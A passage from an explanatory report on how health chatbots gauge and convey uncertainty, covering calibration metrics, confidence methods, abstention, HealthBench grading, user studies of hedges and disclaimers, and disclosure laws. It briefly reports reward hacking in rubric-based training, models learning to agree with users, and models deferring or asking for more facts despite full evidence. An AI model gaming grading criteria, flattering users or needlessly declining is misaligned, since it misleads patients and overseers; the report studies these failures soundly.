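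Two other measures help detect this problem. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

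| Confidence stated for the same 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.218 |
| Always 71% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.206 |
| 75% instead of 90%, 65% instead of 60% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.204 |

Correcting the confidence scores fixes their calibration, but the AUROC stays at 0.56, barely better than chance. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) consider AUROC less useful than calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. But that order matters at least as much as calibration to a reader deciding which answers to check.

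### The probabilities of the output words

Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, software can use the probability of the letter the model chose as a measure of the model's confidence. This needs almost no extra computing.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared using token probabilities with asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The researchers gave nine models 2,522 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.87 for token probabilities and between 0.51 and 0.70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on both. When its token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right,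 compared with 66% below it. For stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. The researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions, so the cut-offs would probably work slightly less well on new ones.

Token probabilities can rank answers well and still be far too high. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found expected calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.24 to 0.49 for two small open models. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of this error. It makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them. Finding that number requires questions with known answers, and the same number may not work for other kinds of question.

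The same study tested expressing doubt as a list of possible answers. Software adds options until the list should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The lists did contain it about that often, but on English questions, one model's lists (Qwen2.5-7B) included 63% of the options on average, or about two and a half out of four. A patient would learn little from a list that ruled out so few options.

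Some newer products return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these "decision models" on 1,273 MedQA questions in October 2026. Of the answers given a probability of at least 90%, between 1.7% and 12.8% were wrong, depending on the model.

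| Decision model | Accuracy on all questions | Answers with at least 90% probability | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 88.3% | 877 | 1.7% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 199 | 3.0% |
| Solar Decide Flash | not compared here | 752 | 12.8% |

Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 systems overall, but its high probabilities were more dependable than Solar Decide Flash's because it gave so few of them. So "90%" can mean quite different things from different systems. A system's probabilities can also change between runs. JEV gave the same probability for its chosen answer in all three runs on only 45% of questions, although the changes were small on average.

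Token probabilities are much harder to use for the paragraphs that chatbots write. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of one exact wording. "Ask a pharmacist first" and "Check with your pharmacist before taking it" give the same advice, but each has only part of that advice's total probability. A long answer also has a lower probability than a short one unless software adjusts for length. Companies often withhold token probabilities, too. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5, and Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because they were unavailable.

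### Asking the model for a number

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. This takes one extra sentence or message and works on any question. But the number need not match the probabilities the model calculated when generating the answer. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, models mostly gave multiples of five above 80, whether they were right or wrong.

More recent models do better by some measures. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The last column, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, shows the ECE each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence every time.

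| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 was hardly better calibrated than a system that always reported certainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearly better calibrated, although two other models were more accurate. The instruction may have worsened some models' calibration, because it was to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant certain.

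Calibration also differed between subjects. Average ECE was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Each specialty had only 100 questions, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy raise ECE in small samples, so some of this error may be due to chance. An underconfident model can have an ECE of 0.10 without making any confident errors, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to say that this score means at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong.

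Tahermazandarani and colleagues found an even lower ECE for GPT-5, 0.04, on 500 MedMCQA questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 80.9%. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly with 90.9% confidence, and the small open model Mistral-7B answered 49.8% correctly with 98.7% confidence.

The researchers also added warnings to the questions, for example that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Confidence barely fell, which they interpret as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the warnings did not remove any clinical details, and accuracy barely changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

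On subjects other than health, good accuracy also doesn't guarantee good confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions about spatial reasoning, mathematics, words in well-known books and facts that a model could not know. Five models had worse Brier scores, where lower is better, than a system that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several models that did much better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103.

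### Sampling several answers

Another method uses disagreement between answers as a sign of doubt:

1. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other.
3. Software measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

A common measure of the spread is semantic entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If eight of ten answers to the ibuprofen question advise the user to ask a pharmacist first and two say the combination is safe, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 0.69 if they split five to five.

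Grouping answers by meaning avoids the problem with different wordings, and the method works without access to token probabilities. However, generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing them takes more. The user would also have to wait longer unless the company ran the requests at the same time. The second model can group answers wrongly, for example by missing a difference in dose.

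Checking for agreement also can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If its training text contained the same mistake about lisinopril in many places, all ten answers could repeat it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous answers were wrong in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It gave the same answer eight times out of eight on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would probably make fewer such errors, but measuring agreement would not reveal the rest.

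Wang and colleagues tried to expose these errors by searching for evidence against each unanimous answer and asking the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. They combined this with a check on whether the eight explanations agreed. The resulting system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and withheld the rest, which lowered the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%.

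### Internal confidence and wording

Most chatbot answers don't include a probability of being right, so readers infer confidence from wording such as "may" or "definitely". A model's token probabilities, the probability it gives when asked and the wording of its answer can all indicate different levels of confidence. For example, a model could assign its answer a probability of 60% and still write "Ibuprofen makes lisinopril less effective" without hedging.

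Tahermazandarani and colleagues compared the first two signals on questions in which they had replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Average stated confidence | Average token probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.1% | 91.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8% | 65.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.0% | 28.0% |

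LLaMA-3's stated confidence was near certainty, while its token probabilities were close to an even split between four options. Those probabilities may be so low partly because of how the researchers extracted them, since small choices about which tokens to count can change the result. GPT-4o's stated confidence was close to its token probability, but both were high even though it chose a wrong option on 62% of these questions. Making a chatbot's wording match its token probabilities would not help a reader if those probabilities were too high.

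### How training affects confidence

After the first stage of training, developers usually have people compare answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this adjustment, and the GPT-4 technical report found that the adjustment made calibration worse. One possible reason is that people prefer answers that sound sure. Models can also learn to agree with the user, and their confidence then depends on the user's beliefs as well as the evidence.

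Scoring can also encourage guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work by Kalai and colleagues, who point out that most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

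Later training does not always damage calibration. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both went through it, and their stated confidence was still fairly well calibrated on medical exam questions. But outsiders can't easily follow progress. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the documents that accompanied nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

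### Declining to answer

A chatbot could decline to answer when its confidence is low. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a chatbot as declining when it gives a reply such as "I don't know", expresses high uncertainty, or points out a problem with the question.

Declining to answer prevents some errors but also withholds some correct answers. If the model in the worked example withheld every answer with 60% confidence, its error rate would fall from 29% to 25%. It would avoid 14 wrong answers but withhold 26 right ones, some of which might have been useful warnings. With better confidence estimates, a model withholds fewer right answers for each wrong one it avoids. When Mariya kept only the fifth of English answers in which Qwen2.5-7B was most confident, leaving the other questions unanswered, the model's error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

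Models often answer when they should not. On the questions without a right answer, GPT-5 chose "Insufficient information" 19.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 chose a wrong option with high confidence less often, on 18.6% of questions compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

This test probably exaggerates the problem. The questions still contained the facts needed to answer them, and only the right option was missing, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true and "none of these" would have been a fairer choice. *CLEAR* (2026) found that the wording of such options strongly affects how often models choose them. After adding "I don't know" to the answers, the researchers judged that only four of 17 models responded logically.

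*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an option to abstain increased models' uncertainty far more than removing key details from the question did. Uncertainty was measured by how many options a model needed to reach 90% coverage, so the extra option may account for part of the increase. Larger models and more elaborate prompts did little to improve abstention.

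Newer models have similar difficulties. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on legal questions and found that the model picked an answer in 60% of cases where none was correct, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Setting a high confidence threshold removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a suitable threshold required questions with known answers.

A health chatbot can also ask for a missing fact or refer the user to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 would give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. It used 50 synthetic cases, each at four stages of completeness. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more half the time, while Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time.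 Whether a chatbot declines to give a diagnosis therefore depends a good deal on the model, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a question is hard.

Referring a question to a clinician when a model declines to answer can carry risks. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which clinicians told that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model.

### How HealthBench grades uncertainty

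HealthBench is OpenAI's main public test of health conversations. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians and included 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own grading criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the benchmark's seven themes, one of which tests whether a model expresses uncertainty appropriately when a case is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak.

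Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a language model judges whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points available. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives an example of how points can reward suitable caution. A user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression, and the criteria include:

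| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the tea is as effective as other antidepressants | −10 |
| Explains that it may support mood but is not enough as the only treatment | +8 |
| Discusses trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effects | +7 |

If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the last two would score 15 out of 15. An answer that discussed the trials carefully but then said the tea was as good as antidepressants would score −3 out of 15, or −20%.

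*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) includes a criterion for a question about repeated vomiting that rewards outlining several possible causes. The instructions for judging it cover both claims stated as certain where doubt remains and hedging about the wrong things or to the wrong degree, so adding "may" to every sentence should not earn full marks. Another criterion gives seven points for suggesting that the user provide more context, such as fever, current medicines or pregnancy.

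This is closer to what patients need than an exam score, but it does not measure calibration. The criteria show whether an answer contains the hedges physicians wanted. To test calibration, researchers would also have to check whether the model's more confident answers were right more often.

Training a model to meet such criteria can also have side effects. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on medical criteria made answers more complete, but in direct comparisons they were worse than the original model's answers on factual correctness, relevance and safety. A model can earn points by adding the items on a checklist, even if the rest of the answer gets worse.

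### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, had made "meaningful gains" in explaining uncertainty. It also said that every GPT-5.6 model had outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of the test. It gave no separate figure for uncertainty.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had described the aim as "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence". Across 3,500 reviewed responses, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. OpenAI also said that the share of health responses its monitoring software flagged for at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months.

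That 71% fall in errors is a large improvement in accuracy if the software detects errors reliably. But OpenAI did not say how common the errors had been, and a fall from 10% to 2.9% is the same percentage as one from 1% to 0.29%. The fall also does not show that the chatbot's wording has become a better guide to which answers are still wrong.

### Why open-ended advice is harder to score

To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence level for each answer and a judgement of whether it is right. Exam questions make both fairly simple, because the model chooses from listed options and the examiners have already decided which is correct. Exam questions also supply the necessary facts, but Freyer and colleagues note that real patients' records may leave a decision unresolved.

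Chatbot advice often contains several claims. An answer about ibuprofen might be right about blood pressure but give the wrong dose and fail to mention kidney disease. Researchers could grade each claim separately, but a missing warning has no confidence level to check. They could grade the whole answer instead, but they would need to decide how many mistakes or omissions make it wrong. An answer that physicians score seven out of ten would count as right with a pass mark of six but wrong with a pass mark of eight. The model's measured calibration would therefore change with the pass mark, even though its answers and stated confidence stayed the same.

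A chatbot's confidence in a long answer is just as hard to define, because "I'm 80% sure" might refer to the diagnosis, the dose or the whole answer. Hedges such as "probably" apply to particular claims, but researchers have no agreed way to turn them into numbers.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests grading how well an answer expresses uncertainty from 1 to 5. A general "please consult a doctor" scores 2. An answer scores 3 if it names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray. To score 5, it must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved and, where relevant, suggest a suitable next step. This rewards more informative wording, but an answer could separate its claims this way and still put some of them in the wrong category.

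*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models on an open-ended task, explaining scans for patients. The models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.124 at most). They expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their most serious errors, including all of Grok's and 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The 88.4% figure means little without the rate for correct explanations, since a model that is highly confident in nearly everything will be highly confident in most of its errors too. The weak correlation is better evidence that patients could not have used the stated confidence to decide which explanations to doubt.

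## Do hedges and warnings change what people believe and do?

A chatbot can fit a hedge to a particular answer, as in "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen may strain your kidneys". The company can also put the same disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", below every answer. Either one helps only if readers notice it and act on it.

### Confident and tentative answers

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 short chatbot conversations, three each on chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten gave accurate advice and five gave inaccurate advice. Eight answers sounded confident and seven sounded tentative. Seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer.

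Accuracy had by far the largest effect. Participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. On average, 75% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of the inaccurate advice. Participants judged accuracy much better than in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, probably because some of the wrong answers were easy to spot, such as the advice to a user with heartburn to "just ignore it". The most convincing wrong answer attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% of participants thought it was accurate.

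Tone made almost no difference. The table compares the ten accurate answers, using averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Accurate answers | How confident the chatbot sounded (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Five with a confident tone | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Five with a tentative tone | 5.33 | 5.16 |

Participants did rate accurate answers as more confident than inaccurate ones (5.36 compared with 4.05). Advice they already believed may have sounded more confident to them. Or the two tones may have been too similar, and the researchers did not check whether readers could tell them apart. For example, the only hedge in the tentative answer about eye strain was "probably".

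The study has other limits. Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate, and no clinician checked their labels. They also used only 15 conversations, when covering every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer for five health problems would have taken 40. Only one of the five inaccurate answers carried a disclaimer, so the study cannot show whether disclaimers protect people from bad advice. Among the answers with a disclaimer, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% for a rash to 89% for the bad heartburn advice. The content of the answer probably explains most of that range.

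### Adding "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, varied only whether an AI's answers included a hedge. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. For two of the AI groups, the researchers added a hedge to a randomly chosen half of the answers.

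| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. Half of the AI's answers were right, so the accuracy figures imply that the gap between the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong ones grew from roughly 28 percentage points to 46 with first-person hedges.

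People's accuracy improved even though the hedges were random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people answered correctly about as often when the AI hedged (75.7%) as when it did not (73.6%), and both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedges seem to have made people more careful with all the answers, much as an effective general warning would.

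Being more careful helped because the AI's answers were so poor. People who researched the questions without it did at least as well as any group that had it. Caution would help less with a current chatbot that is right far more often, and it could lead people to reject more correct answers.

The exact words also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to non-medical questions with different opening phrases.

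| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, so each may be based on only about 25 judgements. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is too large for that. It is also much larger than any effect of tone in Denecke and Gabarron's study, where the hedges were milder and came with a full paragraph of advice that readers could judge for themselves.

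### Confidence scores

Numerical uncertainty scores have helped people less than phrases like "I'm not sure", although they look more precise. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 US graduates eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words the model had given low probabilities.

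| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The smaller gap with a single score could be due to chance, because the differences between the gaps were not statistically significant. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step made people check less, with links opened on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, perhaps because the breakdown looked like a check somebody had already done.

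The researchers deliberately kept the model's own confidence scores, including high scores for wrong answers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the scores a company could easily add today, but it does not show what people would do with well-calibrated scores.

Besides source icons, *When Should I Trust This?* tested signals of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. The researchers attached high and low signals to both right and wrong answers. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 with a low one. Their ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by 0.15 points.

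The signal had the same effect whether the answer was right or wrong, so the two differences should roughly add up. If every right answer had carried a high signal and every wrong one a low signal, the gap between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15. That would double people's ability to tell them apart, but this ability was very low to begin with. Patients who see such signals every day and have something at stake might learn to use them better.

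People also disagree about what a chatbot's stated confidence means. In interviews for the same paper, some of the eight participants took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If a chatbot gave a dose of labetalol and said it was "85% confident", someone using the first meaning would see a 15% chance of error, while someone who assumed the chatbot had double-checked might see no need to check the dose.

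When participants in the experiment learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the chatbot had signalled high confidence. Patients at home often never find out that an answer was wrong, so they may not get the chance to learn which signals to ignore.

### Warnings about AI in general

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual line at the bottom of the screen. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. The baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes". The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards covered either general AI risks or health-specific ones. Two of these groups also read about how language models work, for example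 that they generate text from probabilities and that their sources are hard to trace.

Everyone then read the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about trust. Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 in the baseline group.

The paper reports this difference as *d* = −0.45, a small to medium effect by the usual convention. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Here the difference was −0.40 and the standard deviation about 0.9. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read the cards would trust chatbots less than a randomly chosen person from the baseline group about 62% of the time.

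Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (*d* = −0.26). Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The cards also reduced people's preference for chatbots over search engines for medical questions, but not for companionship.

However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that many participants wrote in their comments that they should be careful and verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how.

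The effects varied with people's knowledge of AI. In the baseline group, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew least, bringing it closer to that of better-informed participants. Only people with more knowledge became surer about when to rely on a chatbot. This analysis was exploratory, and two quiz questions are a weak measure of AI knowledge.

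Zhou and colleagues say the warnings correct excessive trust. That goes further than their data, because they asked about trust in chatbots generally and did not compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones. Participants had also just spent several minutes reading about AI's failures and rating how important each one was, which people are unlikely to do before asking a chatbot a health question.

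A short disclaimer is more realistic, but it may have no effect. In an experiment in Germany in October 2023 (*AI talking science*), Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles. All read the same factually correct chatbot conversation, but half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

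The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. The differences convert to a Cohen's *d* of only about 0.14 and 0.12. People's ratings were much more strongly associated with their existing attitude to chatbots. Many may have overlooked the disclaimer, as 55% failed a question about it afterwards, but the effect was still not significant when those people were left out. All the information was correct, so lowering trust in it would have made people's judgement worse.

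### Why a general warning can't pick out the wrong answers

A disclaimer on every answer, like fluent writing, gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Hedges could give them a reason if they appeared more often on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges 15 of the 20 wrong ones and eight of the 80 right ones. Then 15 of the 23 hedged answers would be wrong, compared with five of the 77 unhedged ones.

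| What the reader sees | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same disclaimer on every answer | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| An answer with a hedge | 8 | 15 | 35% |
| An answer without a hedge | 72 | 5 | 94% |

With these hedges, a reader could accept most unhedged answers and check the other 23. But how useful a hedge is depends on how accurate the model's confidence estimate is, and these estimates are still poor for open-ended medical advice.

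A general warning can help indirectly by prompting people to check an answer, as the random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues seem to have done. Readers must then find any errors themselves, so the benefit depends on whether they have time to check and find a good source. A specific hedge can make checking easier. Unlike "AI can make mistakes", the hedge "I'm not sure this dose is safe for you, because you haven't mentioned your kidney function" gives the reader a question to ask the pharmacist.

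### Can warnings put people off good advice?

Whether discouraging people from using a chatbot helps them depends on what they would do instead. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI answered 74% of the questions correctly. If the system had been right 90% of the time, a warning that made people ignore it would have lowered their accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

Little direct evidence shows that warnings have done this kind of harm. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer wrong answers. Judging by their averages, people seem to have accepted about as many right ones as before. But first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system in future, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant could not trust it because it was "very non-committal". If people responded the same way to real products, a company that hedged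 honestly could lose users to one that sounded certain.

A disclaimer is most dangerous when the chatbot gives a correct urgent warning. A chatbot that says "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance" should not add a sentence that makes the reader doubt it. A disclaimer that sends people to a doctor is safer in this respect than one that only tells them not to trust AI, because calling for help is right whether or not the chatbot has identified the cause.

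### How often do chatbots give disclaimers?

Researchers have found medical disclaimers in anywhere from almost none to nearly all AI answers, mainly because they define disclaimers differently. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each model 500 patient questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers containing such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

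In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 patients' descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms. They also counted referrals, and report in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) that 97% of the answers indicated that the patient should see a professional.

| Study | Models | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | Explicit statement that the AI cannot give medical advice | 26.3% |
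| Sharma and colleagues | Four models from 2025 | The same | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Four models, tested in July 2025 | Advice to consult a professional | 97% |

The decline in disclaimers is probably real, but its size depends on which models the researchers chose. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and one 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but their own results for the four 2025 models average about 10% because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers often. Disclaimer rates also depend on the task. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers and Claude in 60.0%.

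All of these figures cover only the text of the answers, not the permanent warning line at the bottom of the screen in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They also do not cover models released in 2026.

In the study by Reis and colleagues, three of the four models told most patients to see a professional even when two human raters had judged the problem suitable for self-care. Advice that appears in nearly every answer is not much more informative than a disclaimer. But all four models recommended urgent care more often for the more serious cases, so the urgency of the advice could help a patient decide what to do.

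### What disclosure laws require

Disclosure laws mostly deal with whether people know they are talking to a machine. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. From August 2027 at the earliest, the Act will also require makers of AI in medical devices to state how accurate their systems are. That information goes into instructions for the organisation using the system, and patients may never see it.

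In the United States, the federal ban on deceptive business practices covers what companies claim about their chatbots. As of early 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring a warning on AI health answers.

Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The law does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, and it does not cover somebody who asks ChatGPT a question at home. Since January 2026, a second law, AB 489, has banned AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

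None of these laws requires a chatbot to show patients its sources or how certain its answers are. A California clinic could comply with AB 3030 by putting the same two sentences on every message. Patients would know that AI had written the message and whom to call, but not whether that message was likely to be wrong.
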